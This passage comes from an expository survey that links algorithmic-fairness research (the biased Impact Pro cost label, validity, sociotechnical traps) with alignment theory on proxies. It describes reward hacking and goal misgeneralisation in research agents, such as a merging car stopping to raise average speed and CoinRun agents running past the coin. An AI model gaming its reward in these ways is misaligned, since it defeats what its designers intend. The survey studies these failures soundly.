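The explanation was that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If a White patient with four conditions cost $10,000, a Black patient with four might cost about $8,200, and an accurate model of costs would give the Black patient a lower score. The Black patient would have to be sicker to get the same score. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, and to evidence that distrust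 and doctors' attitudes reduce the care Black patients receive.

To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. However, the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital doesn't yet know when it has to choose.

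A second experiment better shows what a new label could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same kinds of data, changing only what each model predicted, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients who scored highest on each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
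|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A manager could have defended any of the three labels. The programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Yet the Black share of the group was almost twice as high under one label as under another.

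### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the existing inputs and training method, added no fairness constraint, and changed the prediction target from cost to an index that combined cost and health. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They agreed to work on a better version for a future release.

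It is less clear what happened to patients afterwards. The study did not name the product, but news reports identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum. A February 2023 draft of *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) included Impact Pro among the systems still in use. The product could have stayed in use with a corrected label, so this does not show whether the bias remained.

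Two members of the original team, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, returned to the general problem in 2021 with "On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B", named after Kerr's essay on misplaced rewards. Their earlier work suggests why a new label may not be enough. According to Wang and colleagues, they had found that four of the six most important variables in a model predicting strokes among emergency patients reflected how heavily people used health care. A count of chronic conditions has a similar weakness, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

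Developers also have to recognize when the label is the problem. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise with 37 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. After a lecture on how design choices cause harm, the students worked in teams to trace a harm to its source. One team was unsure whether its model would predict who *should* receive an organ transplant or who *would* receive one. Another team thought a child-welfare tool harmed Black families because it had only three racial categories, though it is hard to see how that could have caused the harm. The exercise was small and the students had only half an hour, but they had been told what kind of mistake to look for.

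Changing the label has a legal advantage. Many fairness techniques use race to adjust a model, which can raise problems under American discrimination law. A developer who trains several models without race and then compares their effects on each group faces less legal risk. Investigators who examined the lender Upstart under an agreement with the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, rejected the usual fairness techniques partly for this reason. They instead tried different combinations of inputs and found a less discriminatory model that was somewhat less accurate, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model. Black and colleagues thought a search that also covered choices such as the label might have been quicker.

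### Testing whether a label is valid

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias after hospitals had used the algorithm on millions of people. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argued that developers could anticipate many such harms with methods social scientists already used. They started by distinguishing constructs, which nobody can observe directly, from the measurements that stand in for them. A patient's need for care is one such construct.

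Even a simple measurement involves assumptions about error. A ruler gives *h* + *e*, where *h* is a person's true height and *e* is the error. If the errors are as likely to be positive as negative, the average of many readings will approach the true height. But on dating websites, both men and women exaggerate their height, and men exaggerate more, so averaging won't remove the error and comparisons between men and women will be wrong. The clinic's proxy had this kind of error.

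Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the thing being measured has not changed. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the measure was picking up something other than effectiveness. The British benefits system Universal Credit measured claimants' income over monthly periods. Someone whose £1,000 monthly wages arrived on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers might have caught this by checking whether the result changed with the period's start date.

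A reliable measure can still be consistently wrong, so Jacobs and Wallach add seven kinds of validity. They apply several of these to care costs, and data from Obermeyer and colleagues suggest whether care costs meet the rest.

| Kind of validity | Question | Care costs as a measure of care needs |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly, since sicker people tend to cost more |
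| Content | Does the measure capture the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because costs also depend on access to care |
| Convergent | Do the results agree with well-tested measures of the same construct? | Agreement with other cost-based scores would prove little |
| Discriminant | Do the results pick up a different construct? | Yes, they reflect racial differences in access |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts that the measure leaves out? | Not equally, since patients with the same predicted cost differ in health by race |
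| Hypothesis | Do the results support sound claims about the construct? | Poorly, since average scores are similar although Black patients have 1.9 active illnesses and White patients 1.2 |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Sicker Black patients miss out on extra care |

Validity in this sense is a matter of degree, so a developer cannot treat each check as a simple pass or fail. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the checks take time. The checks also require some independent evidence about the construct. Obermeyer and colleagues had blood tests and diagnoses, but researchers who study COMPAS have no comparable record of undetected crimes. If they compare its scores with those of another tool that also predicts arrests, the scores may agree because both tools share the same flaw.

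Some constructs are even harder to measure because people disagree about what they mean. Jacobs and Wallach put fairness in this category. In their account, ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about values, not about how best to measure a shared idea of fairness. When experts argue about values in mathematical terms, the people the tool affects find it harder to take part.

Jacobs (2021) argued in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* that a company that measures the quality of its employees by their past salaries has made a decision about pay and promotion, even if everyone involved regards it as a technical detail. That decision will reinforce existing gaps between men and women. Jacobs connected consequential validity with the laws of Goodhart and Campbell, because a measure can change the behaviour it describes. Validating a label once, before use, would not catch such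 a change.

### Decisions outside the model

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticised fairness research, including some of their own, for treating fairness as a property of the model. A model is only one part of the hospital or court whose decisions patients or defendants experience. They described five "traps" for researchers who leave out the rest of the sociotechnical system, meaning the people and institutions around the technology.

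The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a risk tool recommends releasing 60% of both Black and white defendants before trial. If judges follow every recommendation for white defendants but override a quarter of the release recommendations for Black defendants, they will release 60% of white defendants and 45% of Black defendants, so the tool's equal rates don't guarantee equal treatment.

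Programmers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a tool in a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. They learn to value code that works anywhere, so they may use the same method to sort job applicants, borrowers and defendants. The same problem can arise when a tool moves from one court to another. Wang and colleagues describe a pre-trial tool whose developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the developers' data, so its risk thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

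The formalism trap is the belief that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but might lawfully fire the same person for another reason, though the outcome is the same. Some researchers took a federal guideline for comparing the rates at which employers select different groups and turned it into a mathematical definition of disparate impact. In law, that comparison is only the first step, before arguments about business necessity and alternatives.

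A new tool can also change the behaviour of people around it, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that families marked as high-risk by a Pennsylvania child-welfare tool might withdraw from community networks, leaving the parents more isolated. Finally, the solutionism trap is overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no such technology. For example, simple reminders reduced missed court dates without any prediction of which defendants would fail to appear.

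Software companies usually sell the same product to many customers, which is harder if they heed these warnings. If a team models one court's judges and local rules in detail, other courts cannot safely buy its tool. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* later applied similar ideas to the tender for a public employment service's recommender system and traced how omissions in the requirements spread from the institution down to the algorithm.

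### Letting people contest decisions

If fairness is open to dispute, the people affected need a way to dispute it. Wang and colleagues' demanding standard was that people should be able to see the data about them, learn how the model used it, and have someone review and correct mistakes. None of the eight systems they studied closely seemed to meet it. At one point a fault caused the Pennsylvania tool to miscalculate some risk scores, but the families under investigation did not know and so could not object.

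A formal right of appeal can be nearly useless, as in two cases that *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes. In the first, Idaho sharply cut some disabled people's care allowances. The American Civil Liberties Union asked how the state had calculated them and learned that the method was a trade secret. A lawsuit later revealed that the developers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical entries. Officials who heard appeals had felt unable to question the results. In the second case, Britain was looking for foreign students who had cheated in English tests, and 58 per cent of 58,459 tests were classified as invalid, partly on the basis of voice-recognition software. About 12,500 people appealed against the resulting immigration decisions and 3,600 won, but only a fraction of those won by disproving the accusation.

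Wang and colleagues concede that proper appeals are expensive. Staff have to explain decisions, check records and hear arguments, which uses up much of the time that automation was supposed to save. They count this against the systems, because developers promote them as efficient. An agency might reply that an automated system slowed by appeals could still be cheaper or more consistent than officials working alone.

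Individual appeals also cannot replace outside research, because some errors show up only across many cases. A defendant can point to a mistaken entry in a criminal record, but no patient could have discovered the bias in the health-care algorithm from a single score, which might have predicted that patient's cost correctly. Researchers needed the records of nearly 50,000 people to show that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

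### Refusing the task

Raji and colleagues argued that critics of AI often ask whether a system is fair or explainable before asking whether it works. They reasoned that a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. They examined 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims.

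Some tasks are impossible in principle because there is no plausible link between the data and the target, as with software that claims to detect "criminality" from a face. Others, such as predicting crime, are impossible in practice because police records are incomplete and uneven, and a better algorithm cannot supply the missing data.

Raji and colleagues accept that such arguments can be hard to use because they sometimes rest on disputed philosophical or moral claims. A regulator may want evidence that a particular product failed. The researchers' collection has many examples but, like Krakovna's list of specification gaming, includes only failures.

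In the same paper, Raji and colleagues dismissed the alignment community's main concern, calling fears of losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature". They objected that worrying about misspecified objectives assumes the industry can get AI to carry out any clearly stated goal. But the worry requires only that AI can pursue some misspecified objectives effectively. OpenAI's boat was very good at raising the wrong score, and the health-care algorithm predicted cost well. The cases Raji and colleagues collected also predate the wide use of general-purpose language models. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) nevertheless reproduced their taxonomy in a discussion of general-purpose systems that do not work as people expect.

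Wang and colleagues made a broader case for refusal, which included systems that predict their labels fairly well. They defined predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition covers a college that admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades, but not one that applies a fixed test-score rule or uses a model that imitates past admissions officers.

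Their most basic objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model might correctly predict that two students will leave school, one because of poor marks and the other because the family is moving. Extra tutoring could help only the first. The care programme relied on the similar assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and even a perfect measure of illness would not test that assumption.

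Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Obermeyer had argued in 2015 that a prediction is enough for many policy decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, needs only a forecast, because the umbrella does not affect the rain. Their policy example was hip and knee replacements. Some patients die too soon after surgery to benefit, so a model that predicts deaths could help direct operations to patients likely to live longer.

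Wang and colleagues replied that few real problems are like the umbrella example. In the surgery example, replacing the riskiest 10 per cent of patients with lower-risk ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. That is almost four people for each futile operation avoided, and some of them might have preferred to risk surgery. But the comparison leaves out the patients who would receive the operations instead, so it does not show that the policy would do more harm than good.

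Wang and colleagues add six further objections:

- The target may not match the aim.
- The training data may not match the people the system is used on.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Error rates differ between groups.
- Proper appeals are expensive.
- People change their behaviour to get better scores.

They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimisation and chose eight important ones, including COMPAS and Impact Pro. They found at least some evidence for all seven objections in every case. But for 34 of the 56 combinations of case and objection, the evidence was only partial or circumstantial, which they attributed partly to companies' secrecy.

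Wang and colleagues concluded that predictive optimisation systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify them before use instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. In the 2024 journal version, they reworded the thesis to say that the problems they had identified cause predictive optimisation to "fail on its own terms". They never proposed a complete ban, and they thought a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday needs much less justification than a court that predicts crime, because the stakes are lower. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Liu, Raji and colleagues, a large group that included all four people who wrote the earlier critique, examined how predicting an outcome relates to choosing how to intervene.

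Wang and colleagues suggest that institutions that refuse to predict could instead use simple published categories, like those American states used for early COVID-19 vaccines, or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. People can understand and debate such rules. But organised groups may lobby for better treatment under the categories, and a lottery would be a poor way to set bail. Wang and colleagues also favour reducing the scarcity that makes selection necessary, which may take years and needs political support.

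Leaving the choice to professionals may not remove the bias either. In the care programme, 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent. These figures suggest that, for this programme, an algorithm that predicted health instead of cost could have reached more sick Black patients than the doctors' review did. They do not show how the doctors would have chosen without the cost algorithm, because the doctors were working from its referrals.

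## Alignment research builds a theory of proxies under optimisation, 2018 to 2022

The health-care algorithm harmed Black patients by accurately predicting the wrong quantity, without optimising anything to an extreme. In the same years, alignment researchers studied what happens when a system optimises a proxy much harder. Goodhart's law and Krakovna's list of specification gaming gave them plenty of examples, but didn't explain when further optimisation starts to do damage or how bad it can get.

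### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four ways in which a proxy can stop tracking a goal.

- **Regressional:** choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will tend to be good, but not as good as their height suggests.
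- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for, so its readings become a poor guide to storm damage.
- **Causal:** someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks but they learn nothing more.
- **Adversarial:** other people respond to the measure for their own ends. In a story that may not be true, British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

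Optimising a proxy harder can still improve the outcome. Suppose a candidate's score is their ability plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Someone who scores 4 points above average will typically be 2 points above average in ability, and someone who scores 6 above will be 3 above. High scores overstate ability, but the top scorer is still the best choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on how the errors are distributed. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge differences in ability, a higher score among the top scorers indicates a worse candidate. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law*, later sought a version of this result that does not assume the errors are independent of the goal.

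None of the four variants depends on who bears the error, which was what mattered in the clinic. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) drew on the taxonomy but examined cases in which metrics had harmed people.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's remark that optimisers push neglected variables to extremes. In their model, a human values *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The human gives a robot a proxy that counts only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and the robot raises the proxy as far as resources allow.

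One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, good engagement, diverse content and the community's well-being, and measures total value by adding the four amounts. The squares of the amounts can total at most 100. Suppose no amount can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the system may at some point reach 5 units of all four, for a total value of 20. But it will continue until it has about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, which lowers the total value to about 14.

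Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes, and score higher. Every attribute in the model competes for resources, so none is like the factory's door colour.

The loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. At least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and trades that at first raise utility must eventually lower it, as happens when each further gain adds less utility or takes more resources. Formally, for any level of utility *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* must form a compact set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or brings utility below *u*.

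The proof starts with any level of value *u*, however low. The set of states worth at least *u* is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy by sacrificing a little more of an attribute the proxy omits. The resulting state scores higher than any state worth at least *u*, so it must be worth less than *u*. A robot that pushes the proxy to its limit will therefore end below any level chosen at the start.

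A small example from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the size of the loss. The true value is *x* + *y*, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only *x*. The world starts with *x* = *y* = 3, for a true value of 6. The table adds two lower limits for *y* to Neth's limit of zero.

| Lowest possible *y* | Final *x* | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
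| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

The robot lowers *y* from 0 to −10 to gain only 0.07 of *x* because the proxy gives *y* no weight.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied is to stop the robot from changing attributes that the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledged that this is hard when nobody can list the attributes to protect.

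The other remedy is to let the human update the proxy at regular intervals. This fails if the robot may waste resources, because it could destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. If the robot is efficient, the human can guarantee an improvement by including in the proxy the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. In the example, a little extra resource at the start produces seven times as much revenue as diversity, so the proxy should include revenue and engagement. Once there are 5 units of everything, trading one attribute for another no longer helps, and the robot should stop. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the human to react and must not obstruct the updates. Combining the two remedies let Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee that the robot would reach the best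 possible state.

### Objections to the model

In 2026, Neth argued that the compactness condition was too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not ensure that anyone ends up worse off. If the small example starts with 2 of each, worth 4, and *y* cannot go below zero, optimising the proxy raises the true value to 4.25. It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a worst possible level, although a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

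Neth's replacement compares the result with the present. Optimising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are today if some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and any world in which it falls to that minimum would be worse than today's. The example meets this condition if it starts with 3 of each, but not if it starts with 2.

Neth also criticised the updating remedy. To choose the right attributes at each step, the human must measure all of them and know what each is worth, but people use proxies because they cannot do that. A weaker strategy is to stop the system whenever things seem to be getting worse. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving and a system that people can switch off, but the result may fall well short of the best outcome.

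The model also lets the robot trade any attribute for any other. In practice, the things people value often rise and fall together, so a weak system may find no way to raise revenue without also improving engagement. A stronger system may find a way to raise revenue alone, which would make a proxy that was safe for the weak system dangerous.

A proxy can also fail without leaving anything out. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, considered a reward that gives some credit for a step towards the goal. Suppose an agent completes a task in 100 steps, and the true reward subtracts 1 point for one intermediate step and gives 100 for the last. Repeating the task earns an average of 0.99 points per step by the true reward. If a flawed reward gives 5 points for the intermediate step and the agent can stay at that step, it will collect 5 points per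 step by the flawed reward while losing 1 by the true one.

Learning from comparisons can produce this mistake because people often prefer clips that show progress, and the reward model may learn to reward progress itself. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* that had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but stayed on the top rung.

### When a reward is hackable

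Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know which proxies would be safe however an agent searched. They compared policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If *J*₁ and *J*₂ are a policy's expected totals under two reward functions, the pair is hackable when some policies π and π′ satisfy

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, switching between the two policies can improve one total while worsening the other.

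In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can't choose at random which rooms to clean, because a choice that scores higher on this proxy never leaves fewer rooms clean.

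The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and true value. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the attic policy higher, even though its true value is lower.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this result. When an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in behaviour will raise the expected reward under one function and lower it under the other, because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Restricting the agent to policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy does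 not prevent this, because it still leaves room for small changes.

Skalse and colleagues found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists if the agent has only a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by requiring that the policies' behaviour not all lie along a single line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward must reverse their order, which makes it hackable. The paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with a flawed model of the world, but finds no matching guarantee for finite lists.

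Skalse and colleagues acknowledged that the definition is very strict and stressed that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves a policy the agent would never find. For example, if the reward for a robot learning to wash dishes ranks clean plates above solving climate change, that hardly matters, because the robot is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change.

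*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if maximising it gives a worse true result than the reference policy does. If the reference policy cleans each room half the time, it cleans 1.5 rooms on average. Maximising the two-room proxy cleans at least two, so the proxy is not hackable under this definition, though it is under the stricter one. Like Neth's condition, this definition compares optimisation with what people already have.

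### More capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They built nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. They varied the agents' size and, in some cases, their training time, the precision of their actions or the quality of their observations. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents did worse on the true reward, and in four of those the decline was sudden.

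In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy was average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped on the slip road instead. For example, if ten cars all travel at 25 metres per second after a merge, their average speed is 25. If nine travel at 30 and one stands still, the average is 27, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

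The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the simulations, so a positive correlation did not make a proxy safe. Testing smaller agents did not reveal the sudden changes. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, but every detector they reported did at most slightly better than chance on at least one task.

These results do not show how often real rewards fail, because the researchers chose which flaws to test. In some cases, greater capability was harmless. When agents in the Atari game were rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger agents flew better and earned more points, though some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start.

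### Too much optimisation of a learned reward

By 2022, developers were training language models with reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happened when a language model was optimised too hard for such a score. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so the researchers replaced human judges with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, then optimised against the proxies.

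One method was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The researchers measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual ones by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

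*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* reflects the early gains from optimisation and *b* how quickly they disappear. With the illustrative values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the results are:

| Distance, *d* | Gold score, *R* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues developed the formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to correctly predict results for up to 60,000. But *d* is only about 3.2 at 60,000 answers, and reaching *d* = 5 would require roughly 200 billion, so the table illustrates the shape of the curve rather than a result they observed.

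Reinforcement learning, their other method, produced a similar rise and fall, described by a different formula, *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*). Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. A penalty for moving away from the original language model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the best gold score for a given distance, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

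Gao and colleagues linked these curves to the four variants of Goodhart's law. Regressional errors make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but cannot make it fall if they behave like the errors in the bell-curve example. The fall therefore suggested an extremal failure. For example, a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were better might give high scores to answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

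Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not over-optimise more, which seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. But Gao's team compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the larger model started with better answers and had less to gain. Neither study supports a general rule that size alone causes reward hacking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites both the model of neglected attributes and these experiments as work on limiting optimisation. It notes that agents exploiting flawed rewards have typically behaved in unintended but benign ways.

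### A correct objective, wrongly learned

Even an agent trained on a perfect reward might not pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a model a mesa-optimiser if it learns to search for plans that achieve some goal of its own. The outer alignment problem is making the training objective match what the programmers want, and the inner alignment problem is making the model's own goal match the training objective.

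If a maze agent is rewarded for reaching a door and every door in training is red, it might learn to look for doors or for red things. It would score perfectly in training either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully go to the wrong place. The reward was correct, so rewriting it would not fix the problem. Hubinger and colleagues offered theory and analogies, and said the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers were very poorly understood.

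Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this experimentally by judging agents on their behaviour, without needing to find a search process inside them. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. It missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see the coin would have, so it did not ignore it completely.

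In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, which required keys. They had trained with too few keys to open every chest, and when keys became plentiful they often collected them all before opening the remaining chests. They had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, although the reward was only for opening chests.

Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin when it kept training in the changed levels, without any new information about rewards. The original result therefore did not show a fixed limit on what agents can learn. But varying the coin's position is easy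 only if designers already suspect that it matters.

### Shortcuts in classifiers

Machine-learning researchers call a similar failure in classifiers shortcut learning. The husky classifier was trained on correct labels but learned to detect snow. Langosco and colleagues compared goal misgeneralisation with models that depend on unreliable features.

Shortcuts become a fairness problem when they work better for one group than another. Suppose the clinic had correct records of everyone's need, but almost all the patients in its training data came from group A. A model might learn to predict need from the number of doctor visits, which tracks need well in that group. If people in group B make fewer visits for the same need, the model will underestimate their need.

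This calls for a different remedy from label choice bias. A test against correct labels for group B would reveal the mistake, so a fairness constraint could catch it, and training on more patients from group B would probably help. Neither would have worked for label choice bias, where the labels themselves were wrong. Fairness research therefore has a fairly close equivalent of the inner alignment problem. The comparison is limited because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, it is hard to separate a classifier's capabilities from its goal, while an agent can use its capabilities to bring about far worse situations than any it encountered in training.

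### One true utility function

Most of these models assume one true reward or utility function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left combining several people's preferences to future work. Neth notes that if the attributes include different people's well-being, the model assumes someone has already decided how to weigh one person's against another's. Gao and colleagues used a single gold model's scores to label every comparison, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels contained no disagreement.

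One of Pan and colleagues' cases shows how much depends on this assumption. Their diabetes agents learned to reduce patients' health risks, and larger ones did this better by giving more insulin. The researchers counted this as misaligned because they took the view of a poorer patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. For a patient who cared only about health and did not have to pay, the proxy would have been the true reward, and the larger agents would have been better aligned.

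The theorem about hackable rewards leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose two people rank an agent's possible policies differently and neither is indifferent between them all. A proxy that is safe for one of them must either rank every policy as that person does or treat all policies as equally good, which would give the agent nothing to pursue. No proxy can match both rankings, so any useful compromise is hackable from at least one person's point of view, even if the designer knows exactly what both of them want.

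## Early attempts to join the two accounts, 2018 to 2021

While some alignment researchers were proving theorems about a single true reward, others drew on fields that had long dealt with conflicting interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared reward functions with contracts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell had helped develop the cooperative game and inverse reward design at Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield worked on law and economics at the University of Southern California. Over the next three years, several other papers treated discrimination and runaway optimisation as parts of one problem, and most eventually raised the question of who should choose the objective.

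### Gaps in contracts and rewards

A complete contract would say what an employee earns for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers had long accepted that such contracts are usually impossible, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found that most of the reasons also apply to reward functions. Nobody can foresee every situation, and working out the terms takes time and money. Contracts must omit some things that matter because a court could not check them, much as reward functions must omit some goals because no known method can teach them. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to renegotiate or let a court decide once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore called misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

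They described fairness and bias as alignment problems too, since a fair hiring model has to pursue a complicated human goal, such as choosing people by ability and not by race or gender. Under their definition, a system could be misaligned with its designer, its user or anyone else it affects, so a hiring model that suited the employer could still be misaligned with the applicants.

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when only part of a job can be measured, an employer may do better to weaken the reward for that part. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, engineers might need to weaken a self-driving car's reward for speed if they cannot reliably reward it for cooperating with other drivers. The comparison is imperfect because a teacher on a fixed salary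 may still care about the pupils, while a constant reward gives a machine no incentive to act.

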